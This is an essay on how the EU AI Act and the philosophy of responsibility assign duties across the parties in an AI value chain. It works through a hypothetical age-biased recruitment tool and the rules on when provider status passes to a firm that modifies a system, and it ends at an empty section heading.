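# Assigning responsibility through legal roles in AI value chains

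## Legal roles and the many parties behind one AI product

Most AI products involve several parties. One company trains a general model, another adapts it, a third builds it into a working tool, and others sell and use the tool. This sequence of parties is called the AI value chain. Lawmakers mostly assign responsibility for the result through legal roles, which are categories that each carry a fixed set of duties. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a firm's duties depend on its role, such as provider, deployer or importer. Financial regulators in the United Kingdom also assign duties to named managers within firms.

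AI value chains used to be shorter. An older, task-specific system, such as a credit-scoring program, did one job. Its developer and customer often built it together, so both could foresee most of the ways it might do harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems with general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. A firm can adapt a general-purpose model without knowing how its maker built it, and the maker may not know that anyone has adapted it, or why.

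### One recruitment tool, five firms

In a hypothetical case, a US laboratory trains a general-purpose language model. A specialist firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on records of past hiring decisions. A Canadian company builds a recruitment tool on the fine-tuned model and sells it under its own name. An Irish company imports the tool into the EU, and a German employer uses it to sort job applications. Under the instructions, a recruiter should review each rejection, but the employer drops this step after a few busy months. The tool then rejects several well-qualified older applicants.

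| Party | Role | What the role means |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | Provider of the model | Develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name |
| Specialist firm | Downstream modifier | Changes a general-purpose model that another party made |
| Canadian company | Integrator, and provider of the system | Builds a model into an AI system, the working product |
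| Irish company | Importer | Places on the EU market a system bearing the name of a party outside the EU |
| German employer | Deployer | Uses an AI system under its authority in a professional capacity |

Not every label in the table is a category in the Act. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, uses "operator" to cover providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Integrators are not included, but the Canadian company still counts as an operator because it is the provider of the finished system. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, also lists the Act's term for such a firm, "downstream provider", which means a provider that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or someone else's.

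The specialist firm is harder to classify. Recital 88, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions parties that supply services such as retraining to the provider of a high-risk system, and says they should give that provider information under a written agreement. Whether the firm is more than a supplier can depend on how much it changed the model. The provider category also includes a company that "has" a system developed. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that this wording leaves open how much control over an outside contractor makes the client a provider.

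The rejected applicants are not on the list of operators. The Austrian regulator RTR notes in *Actors* that "affected persons" appear in the Act but are not among its actors. It also notes that the drafters took much of the scheme from EU product law.

### The problem of many hands

It is often hard to hold anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to a policy in many different ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official caused and chose.

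Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if we blame only individuals, we punish some who could not have prevented the outcome, or we let them "take responsibility" in public without suffering any consequences. If we blame only the organisation, we treat all its members as equally guilty or excuse them all. Under his test, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who failed to foresee a particular subordinate's mistake if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

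Under this test, each of the five firms can offer a defence. The laboratory did not know that anyone would screen job applicants with its model. The specialist firm used the records it could get. The Canadian company told its customers to keep a human reviewer, the importer never touched the model, and the employer bought a finished product that it could not look inside. These can all be true at once. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same pattern in general terms: developers know a model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, users know how they use it but may not know its weaknesses, and nobody has a complete picture.

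The value chain is a worse case than Thompson's in one respect. His officials all work for one government, where somebody has authority over all of them, but nobody has authority over all five firms. Contracts connect each firm only to its neighbours, so the German employer may never have dealt with the American laboratory.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, carried the problem over to computing in 1996. She later went back over the argument with three co-authors, in Cooper, Moss and colleagues' *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). By accountability she meant that somebody steps forward to answer for a harm, and she described four barriers to it:

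- Many hands is the barrier she took from Thompson.
- "Bugs" become an excuse when developers treat software errors as natural hazards that nobody could have helped.
- The computer becomes a scapegoat when people blame it as if it were a moral agent, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- Ownership without liability is the arrangement under which software companies keep the rights in their products and disclaim responsibility for them, often in terms that a customer clicks through.

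All of these can arise in the recruitment case. The employer can tell an applicant that the system decided, and the Canadian company can point to a clause in its licence. Cooper and colleagues observe that machine learning has also made blaming bugs more plausible than it was in 1996, because some error is inherent in statistical models. If a model is 94% accurate in tests, its developer can say that any wrong rejection is part of the expected 6%.

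Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels of computing. No single person inside a company makes every development decision, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and software runs on hardware that may be faulty. The classic case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. It massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the interface was bad, and accident reports were poorly followed up. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety, that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person,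 since each failing might not have killed anyone without the others.

General-purpose models add another layer of parties, because a company that builds on a pre-trained model takes in a component made by many people, most of whom it doesn't know. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through such layers as a technical challenge that people can meet. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that once somebody has fine-tuned a model and built it into a product, nobody can cleanly divide the result into one party's part and another's, so a court would have to work out in detail what each change did. Both may be right, since a long inquiry might succeed where a short one fails, but a rejected job applicant usually can't pay for a long one.

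### Duty, liability, answerability and causal contribution

Asking who is "responsible" for the rejections raises at least four questions, which can have different answers. People often mix them up. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, criticizes writers for confusing responsibility with liability and so losing sight of much that is useful in the idea of responsibility.

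A party owes a duty before any harm occurs. If the importer must check certain documents before it sells the tool and fails to do so, it breaks its duty on the day of the sale, even if the tool never treats an applicant unfairly.

Liability here means having to pay compensation after a harm, and it can fall on parties who did little to cause it. In product liability, as Wang and colleagues note, an injured person can hold every party in the chain of commerce liable, and the court leaves those parties to settle among themselves who finally pays. That may be good enough for compensation, but it gives the parties much less guidance about who should have tested the tool on older applicants.

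Answerability means having to explain one's actions. Cooper and colleagues take their account of it from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, a parliamentary committee or a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify what it did. The forum questions the actor and passes judgment, and the actor may face sanctions. Any such arrangement must specify who answers, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. The actor who answers need not have caused the harm. A society may choose an actor because it is wealthy, because it is able to explain, or because of its position in a hierarchy. The German employer's head of personnel might have to account for the rejections to a regulator without ever having opened the tool.

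Causal contribution is the difference a party's conduct made to an outcome, given what the others did. The usual test is whether the outcome would have happened but for that conduct. Suppose the hiring records favoured younger people, and a recruiter checking the rejections would have caught the mistakes. Then the applicants would have got through if either the specialist firm had used better records or the employer had kept the review. Each firm's conduct made the whole difference, given what the other did, so the two contributions do not add up to 100%.

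The test has the opposite problem when each of two causes would have been enough alone. If the laboratory's model already marked older applicants down enough to produce the rejections, and the hiring records alone would also have produced them, each firm can say that the rejections would have happened anyway. Thompson replies that if this excuse worked for one party, it would work for all, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. On that reading, both firms caused the rejections.

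Thompson also distinguishes being one cause among many from being singled out as *the* cause, which depends partly on what we expect of people in that position. An oil executive who neglected a duty may have contributed less to a spill than the crew on the rig and still deserve to be named first. Similarly, the employer's abandoned review stands out because somebody was supposed to carry it out. If nobody had ever expected a review, its absence would seem like part of the background. Because causal judgments depend partly on duties, a law that assigns duties will affect whom people later see as having caused the harm.

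### What a legal role does

Legal roles assign duties before anything goes wrong, so firms can work out their obligations from what they do in the value chain, without waiting for an accident and a trial. *Recital 83* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives legal certainty in a complex value chain as the reason for this approach. It adds that a party acting in more than one role must meet the duties of all of them, so the Irish company would owe two sets of duties if it took on a second role.

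Legal roles also weaken the excuses that the problem of many hands depends on. For example, ignorance is a poor excuse for a party that had a duty to find out.

Thompson reached a similar idea by a different argument. He conceded that the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis is greater than the sum of the individual faults, however carefully we apportion them. He therefore proposed that an organisation, or whoever oversees it, name particular people in advance to watch over its structure and correct the defects. If they neglect that job, "we will know whom to blame", even when many people contributed to the disaster. He admitted that this adds to the number of people involved. He also noted that overseers need to be independent of the people they watch, yet the best knowledge of an organisation comes from being close to them.

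Legal roles for AI fall either on firms, as with the AI Act's provider, deployer and importer, or on individuals inside a firm, as with a senior-manager regime, which ties areas of a business to named people who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. In both cases the law attaches duties to a position, which is only a rough guide to what its holder did, knew or could have changed. The Irish importer has a role in the Act but may have had no influence on how the tool ranks people, while the specialist firm, which may have changed that ranking more than anyone else, has no named role. A manager who signs for "recruitment systems" at the German employer may understand neither the model nor the records behind it.

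Whether either form matches what the parties do is partly an empirical question, which depends on how far a small change can alter a model, whether anyone can measure the effect of each party's conduct, and what information passes along the chain. Reed and colleagues argue that placing every obligation on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. A defender of fixed roles can reply that a party's duties need not match its contribution, as long as it can carry them out. That reply works for the employer, which could have kept its reviewer, but less well for an importer that has no means of testing the model.

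## The case for fixed roles: duties under the EU AI Act

The roles in the AI Act come from EU product-safety law, which puts the main duties on the manufacturer because it designs the product and can change it. A company that makes lifts or medical devices must assess its product against the legal requirements, keep a technical file and affix the CE marking, which declares that the product complies. Importers and distributors must check for the marking and the required documents, but they don't have to repeat the manufacturer's tests. They must not pass on a product that they have reason to think breaks the rules. EU lawmakers set out this scheme in 2008 in Decision 768/2008/EC, a template for product laws.

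In the AI Act, the manufacturer became the provider. The drafters kept the importer, the distributor and the authorised representative, who acts in the EU for a provider based elsewhere. They added the deployer, presumably because the effects of an AI system depend so much on how the customer uses it. They also kept some of the old wording, such as the importer's duty to make sure that storage and transport don't compromise a high-risk AI system's compliance. This duty makes sense for a ventilator but makes very little sense for a recruitment tool delivered over the internet.

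### A second layer for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into levels of risk, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The proposal dealt with finished systems, as product law does. An inspector can assess a lift for its use in carrying people, and a recruitment tool for its use in sorting applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use on which to base a level of risk.

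The Council, which represents the member governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Together they added a chapter on general-purpose models, which regulates a model by its capabilities. The final Act, published in July 2024, therefore has two layers of duties, and a product such as the recruitment tool falls under both.

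### What each role owes

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* lists risk management, good-quality data, technical documentation and automatic logs among these requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, has the current wording of Articles 22 to 27. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces most of Article 16's list of provider duties.

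| Role | Articles | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | 16 | Meet the technical requirements; run a quality management system; keep documentation and logs; complete the conformity assessment; draw up the EU declaration of conformity; affix the CE marking; register the system; correct it or withdraw it if it does not comply |
| Authorised representative | 22 | Verify the provider's declaration, documentation and assessment; keep the papers for 10 years; deal with authorities; resign and inform them if the provider breaks the rules |
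| Importer | 23 | Verify the assessment, documentation, CE marking and appointment of a representative; hold back a system that it has sufficient reason to consider non-compliant; add its own name and address; keep papers for 10 years |
| Distributor | 24 | Verify the CE marking, declaration and instructions; hold back a system that it has reason to consider non-compliant; correct, withdraw or recall one that it has already supplied, or see that another party does |
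| Deployer of a high-risk system | 26 and 27 | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it and suspend its use if it presents a risk; keep logs for at least six months; inform the people it affects; in some cases, assess the impact on fundamental rights |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | 53 to 55 | Document the model for authorities and for firms that build on it; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere; for the most advanced models, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm |

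The last deployer duty, in Article 27, applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

A firm that holds several roles has the duties of each. If the US laboratory built a recruitment tool on its own model and screened its own applicants in Dublin, it would be the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. Its supervisor would also change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The AI Office also supervises the deployer if the deployer belongs to that group. When separate firms make the model and the system, as in the original recruitment case, the AI Office supervises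 only the model and national authorities supervise the rest.

### The recruitment tool under the table

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Most of the table will therefore apply to the recruitment tool when the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027.

The Canadian company will have the most to do because it is the system's provider. Besides the work before the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs in use (recital 81, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16*). It must also show that the tool complies if a national authority makes a reasoned request. But the company will carry out the assessment itself, because among the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body.

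A Canadian provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate, which adds a sixth firm to the case unless the Irish importer accepts the mandate and holds both roles. Combining the roles would save money but weaken one of the checks, because the importer must verify that the provider has appointed a representative and would be verifying its own appointment.

The German employer would breach Article 26 if it dropped the recruiter's review, because deployers must follow the system's instructions, which called for one. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The employer may organise that work as it likes, as long as it is done. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. As an ordinary private employer, it does not have to assess the impact on fundamental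 rights.

The laboratory has no duty to make hiring fair, but if it offers its model in the EU, it must describe the model to firms that build on it. EU-OSHA (2024) lists a separate annex of the Act for that documentation. The specialist firm still has no row of its own, only its written agreement with the Canadian company, though it could become a provider under Article 25 if it changed the system enough. No firm in the case is a distributor, but a German software shop that resold the Irish company's copies would be one.

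### The case for fixing duties in advance

Fixed roles are most useful where the facts are hardest to establish. Proving what caused the rejections would mean separating the effects of the model, the hiring records and the missing review. To enforce Article 26, an inspector only needs to show that the instructions required a review and that the employer stopped doing it. This is possible even before the tool has rejected anyone unfairly. It is no defence for the employer to argue that the rejections would have happened anyway, because the breach is the missing review.

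The legal certainty that the drafters wanted also helps firms plan. Before signing a contract, the Irish company can read Article 23, estimate the cost of the checks and decide whether the tool is worth importing. It can do this without knowing how the laboratory trained its model or what the specialist firm did to it. If each party's duties depended on its influence over the outcome, the importer would need some of that information just to learn its own.

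Roles also give EU authorities someone in the EU to deal with. The Act covers providers outside the EU, but a German inspector can't inspect an office in Toronto. Even the AI Office may enter only premises in the EU when it inspects a firm whose systems it supervises. The representative's mandate must therefore let authorities address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of the provider. The importer must keep the declaration of conformity and the instructions for ten years, so if the Canadian company went bankrupt after four, an authority could still get them in Ireland.

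The duties also overlap, and nobody has to settle who was at fault before reporting, which makes it harder for a problem to go unreported while the parties blame one another. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Age discrimination could qualify, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the employer can't reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the employer.

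### The importer as a test

The importer is the hardest role to justify for anyone who thinks that duties should follow fault. The Irish company did not influence how the tool ranks people. Its sale caused the rejections only in the sense that the employer would not have had the tool without it, which is equally true of whoever hosted the download. Yet the importer can break the Act by itself, and authorities can fine it.

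A defender of roles can answer that the law aims to prevent harm and make enforcement easier, as well as to blame the right party. The importer can keep a non-compliant tool out of the EU by declining to sell it, and a provider that expects importers to ask for a declaration has a reason to prepare one. After the sale, the importer gives authorities an address, a set of papers and a firm that must cooperate. The law faults the importer only if it skips its checks, and then for skipping them rather than for the rejections. A pharmacist has a similar duty to check a prescription that a doctor wrote, and few people think that unfair.

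But unlike a pharmacist, who can recognise a dangerous dose, the importer may have no way to recognise a biased ranking. Article 23 requires the importer to check before a sale that there is an assessment, a technical file, a marking with its accompanying papers, and a representative. Since the Canadian company assesses its own tool, the importer only confirms that the company has checked its own work. The tool could pass and still turn away well-qualified older people. The importer must hold back a system if it has "sufficient reason" to consider it non-compliant, but an importer that runs no tests will seldom find one. These checks should therefore stop providers that ignored the Act and some that forged their papers, but they will rarely stop one that did the paperwork and made an honest mistake about its model.

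There may be no importer. If the Canadian company sells the tool to the German employer directly from its website, no EU firm places it on the market under a foreign name, and Article 23 applies to nobody. A maker of heavy machinery finds it harder to do without a European trading partner. For software, authorities will often have to rely on the authorised representative, which can hand over documents and pass on demands but can't retrain a system. The representative can also resign, and must do so if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. The provider is then in breach because it has no representative, but authorities have also lost their local contact.

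Fines for breaching these duties are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and mid-sized firms the cap is the lower figure. An importer with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000, which might be less than its profit on a popular tool. Authorities can apply more pressure by ordering the tool off the EU market, which would end the Canadian company's sales there even though it is based outside the EU.

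Adding checkpoints can also make each check less thorough. Thompson admitted that appointing overseers increases the number of people involved. The representative, the importer and any distributor would all look for the same declaration, and each could assume that one of the others had read the file behind it. The Act doesn't require any of them to test the tool again, so they could all meet their duties without anyone except the provider examining how it treats older applicants.

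The importer's role is easy to defend as a way of enforcing the law, but its value in preventing biased hiring depends almost entirely on the quality of the provider's own assessment. The employer's role does more to prevent bias, because a recruiter who reads the rejected applications can catch a mistake that isn't recorded in any document.

### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that the Act lists by purpose and a year later for those in regulated products, but the amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates shortly before the first arrived.

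| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the model duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment tools |
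| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Union's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Standards matter because the Act presumes that a provider that follows them complies. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. This weakens the argument that fixed roles provide certainty. The Canadian company knows that it is the provider, but what it most needs to know is how good its data must be and what testing on older applicants would satisfy an authority, and it can't yet be sure of either.

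The new dates also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. One copy on the market by then exempts the whole model line. If the Canadian company lawfully sells a single copy in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without owing the high-risk duties, and its importer and private customers won't owe them either. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The rule spares firms from reassessing products they designed under earlier law, but it can also discourage improvements. If the company redesigned its ranking to treat older applicants fairly, the redesign might count as a significant change and bring in all the duties it had avoided.

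Enforcement has started at the other end of the value chain, with model providers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that these providers have had duties since August 2025, but that the Commission could not investigate or fine them until a year later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the market.

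The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

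In both sets of requests, the AI Office could act on a company's role alone. It did not have to trace any harm to the company before asking for a document that every model provider must have. This is some evidence for the practical case for roles, but a request for information is an early step, and we can learn little from it about whether the answers will make a model safer.

In the recruitment case, authorities can so far enforce only the laboratory's duties in the table. The Canadian company can already complain about the laboratory through a channel that the Commission opened for firms that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Until December 2027, the Irish importer has nothing to verify under Article 23, and the German employer can drop its reviewer without breaching Article 26, though it must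 still obey the law against age discrimination.

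## When a role passes to the party that changes the product

A provider can answer for the product it assessed, but other firms may change that product after the sale. If an employer retrains a recruitment tool on its own records, the technical file behind the CE marking no longer describes the tool in use. Under the AI Act, provider status can therefore move to the party that made the change. Article 25 sets this rule for AI systems, and it will apply to recruitment tools when the other high-risk duties do. No article sets a matching rule for general-purpose models, but the European Commission supplied one in guidelines, which matters now because the duties for those models already apply.

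A firm can become a system's provider by changing the system's name or purpose or affecting its compliance, but whether it becomes a model's provider depends in practice on how much computing it uses to change the model.

### Three ways to become a system's provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

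- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A new name is the easiest of these changes to check. If the Irish importer sold the Canadian recruitment tool under its own brand, it would take on all of the provider's duties, even without changing the code. The tool would no longer bear a foreign firm's name, so the case would no longer have an importer. This makes some sense, because customers and inspectors will turn first to the firm on the label. The Act lets the two firms divide the duties differently by contract, so the Canadian company could agree to keep doing the work. It is less clear whether an authority would have to respect that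 division or whether the contract would bind only the two firms.

Article 25(3) has a similar rule for AI inside regulated products. If a manufacturer sells a medical device under its own name and the device contains a high-risk AI safety component, the manufacturer counts as the component's provider, even if a software firm wrote it. The same rule would have applied to machinery makers. But the 2026 amendments moved machinery into a group of products whose own safety laws will include the AI requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

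A firm can change a system's purpose without any technical change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prewritten prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The chat system is unchanged, but the company has given it a high-risk purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

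Whether the role passes is harder to decide when nobody chooses the new purpose. In Schnurr's next example, a company gives the same chat system to all its staff as an office assistant. The personnel department still ranks candidates by hand, but its members use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If that were enough to change the purpose, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems, mostly without knowing it.

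In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance that gives a rough test for which systems are high-risk. According to Mayer Brown, a system that refers a person to relevant data may be doing preparatory work, which can keep it out of the high-risk category. One that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation has a "decisive role" and can't use that exception. A plain summary of a CV would probably qualify for the exception, while a table that scores five candidates would not. Many real requests to an office assistant fall between these two examples.

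The draft also affects who was the provider in the first place. A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The chat company would then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, so it has a strong reason to prohibit recruitment use in its terms.

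### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment.

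If a provider planned for a change and assessed its effects, the change is not a substantial modification, however large it is, but a small unplanned change can be. Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after they are sold. Such a system may change within the limits its provider set in advance and recorded in the technical file, but changes beyond those limits could require a new assessment.

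The idea comes from ordinary product law, where a customer who rebuilds a machine can become its manufacturer. Schnurr notes that under the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on product rules, a firm that changes a product need not repeat tests on the parts its change did not affect. This may help less with machine learning, because retraining a model can alter its answers to almost any question, and the firm may not know which old test results still hold.

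### CERRE's hiring case

Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. In the paper's main example, a retailer buys a system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it only for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined competency profile. Later the retailer's personnel department also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion. The department feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which were not part of its original training data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they fit the job.

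Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor had not anticipated it. Promotion is a separate high-risk use in the Act's list, and the new data and the video feature could change how well the system works and for whom. The retailer would then become the provider and need its own quality management system for AI, technical file and conformity assessment. When Schnurr considers the changes separately and varies them, the answers become much less certain.

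In one variant, the retailer leaves the system as it is but uses it for every job it advertises. Schnurr regards a move from one listed high-risk use to another as substantial, but finds the law ambiguous on expansion within a single use such as recruitment. Ranking would-be accountants looks like a new purpose, because a system's purpose includes the context of use the vendor intended, and the vendor assessed a profile for entry-level jobs. But the definition requires a change to the system, and the retailer has changed only its own behaviour. The simpler reading may be that the retailer has misused the product. It would then remain a deployer and would breach its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions.

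Suppose instead that the department regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind as the old, but retraining may slightly change the system's relative accuracy across demographic groups. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits, such as a maximum fall in accuracy for applicants over 50, the retailer can remain a deployer by staying within them. If the vendor never considered retraining, a drop in accuracy for older applicants could affect compliance and make the retailer the provider. The retailer would have to run the tests expected of a provider to find out whether its role had changed.

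The department might also use the vendor's settings page to adjust the weights in the score and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Giving more weight to recent qualifications could push older applicants down the list, even though the department has changed no code or training data. The vendor built these controls and must have expected customers to use them, but it may not have tested every setting. A careful vendor would test a range of settings and lock the rest.

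In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor is already the provider, so no role passes to another party. The system may still need a new conformity assessment if the vendor did not plan for such an update in the old one. A vendor can hardly assess a model that doesn't exist yet, but it could specify in advance which tests any replacement must pass.

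Most of these answers depend on what the vendor wrote in its initial assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs the vendor more at the start but lets customers adjust the product safely. A narrow one is cheaper, but customers who make ordinary adjustments risk becoming providers. A large retailer may negotiate the assessment's scope before it buys, but a small one will probably take what the vendor offers.

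Schnurr also suggests that future guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risk, including changes to human oversight. If the Commission agreed, the German employer that dropped its recruiter's review might become the provider of the tool, as well as a deployer in breach of Article 26. That would be odd, because the employer would have to assess a product it can't look inside, when the obvious remedy is to restore the recruiter's review.

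The definition also applies to one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a system on the ward uses that estimate to set how easily its alarm goes off. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance. This is probably not a substantial modification, so neither vendor's role changes. But the ward system now receives estimates unlike those in its validation tests and may work less well, although nobody has modified it.

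Schnurr recommends that routine updates should generally fall outside the definition, because firms might otherwise stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all CERRE members, supported or advised the project and would benefit from a narrow definition, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity. Regardless of those interests, an employer that learns its tool is unfair to older people should be able to correct it without taking on every duty of a provider. Schnurr also warns that many small updates could add up to a different product, and suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on their combined effect.

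The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and Mayer Brown's 30 July update on the Commission's recent guidance does not include them. Until they appear, a retailer that wants to know which of these changes would make it a provider can rely only on the definition, the *Blue Guide* and legal advice.

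### What the first provider still owes

When provider status passes to another party, the first provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". If the retailer rebuilt its copy, the vendor would presumably remain the provider of its other customers' copies. Article 25(2) would still require the vendor to help the retailer, as the new provider, comply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, replaced this paragraph but kept most of its substance. The 2024 text already required the first provider to cooperate closely, share the necessary information, and give the technical access and other assistance that the new provider could reasonably expect. The new text adds three particular things that the first provider must do where they are relevant:

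- make available enough technical documentation to assess compliance with the provider duties in Article 16;
- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The information about known failures may be the most valuable to the retailer, since the vendor might have learned years ago that the system marks down people with career gaps. The list does not specify what form the access should take, how quickly the vendor must respond, or what happens when the documents contain trade secrets.

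The lawmakers also kept an exemption, under which the paragraph does not apply if the first provider has made clear that its product is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This wording fits a system that was not high-risk to begin with, so the chat company could use the exemption, but the vendor of a recruitment tool could not easily do so, because its product is already high-risk. The old text mentioned only relief from handing over documentation, while the new one also mentions relief from cooperating. The drafting is a little careless. Read literally, the exemption makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence under which the first provider stops being the provider, and the lawmakers are unlikely to have meant that.

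Under the exemption and the draft guidance on intended purpose, the chat company can exclude recruitment in its terms and so keep its own system out of the high-risk category and avoid having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer becomes the provider and must complete a conformity assessment of a system built on a model it did not train, with no right under this paragraph to see the documents. A defender of the rule can point out that the terms warned the customer. The rule is fair to a company that built its product against clear terms, but harsher on one whose staff gradually began using an assistant for hiring. It also doesn't protect the applicants, who would be safer if the chat company shared what it knew.

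Schnurr also asks where the provider must state the restriction to qualify for the exemption, and whether it must back the restriction with technical safeguards. Schnurr further asks whether a firm that has excluded high-risk uses could still owe information under Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to make written agreements with high-risk providers and contains no such exemption.

The original provider may not know that its role has ended. Schnurr finds that a firm that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider. It is also unclear whether the original provider must watch for modifications, which would be difficult for a company that serves many customers over the internet.

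### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

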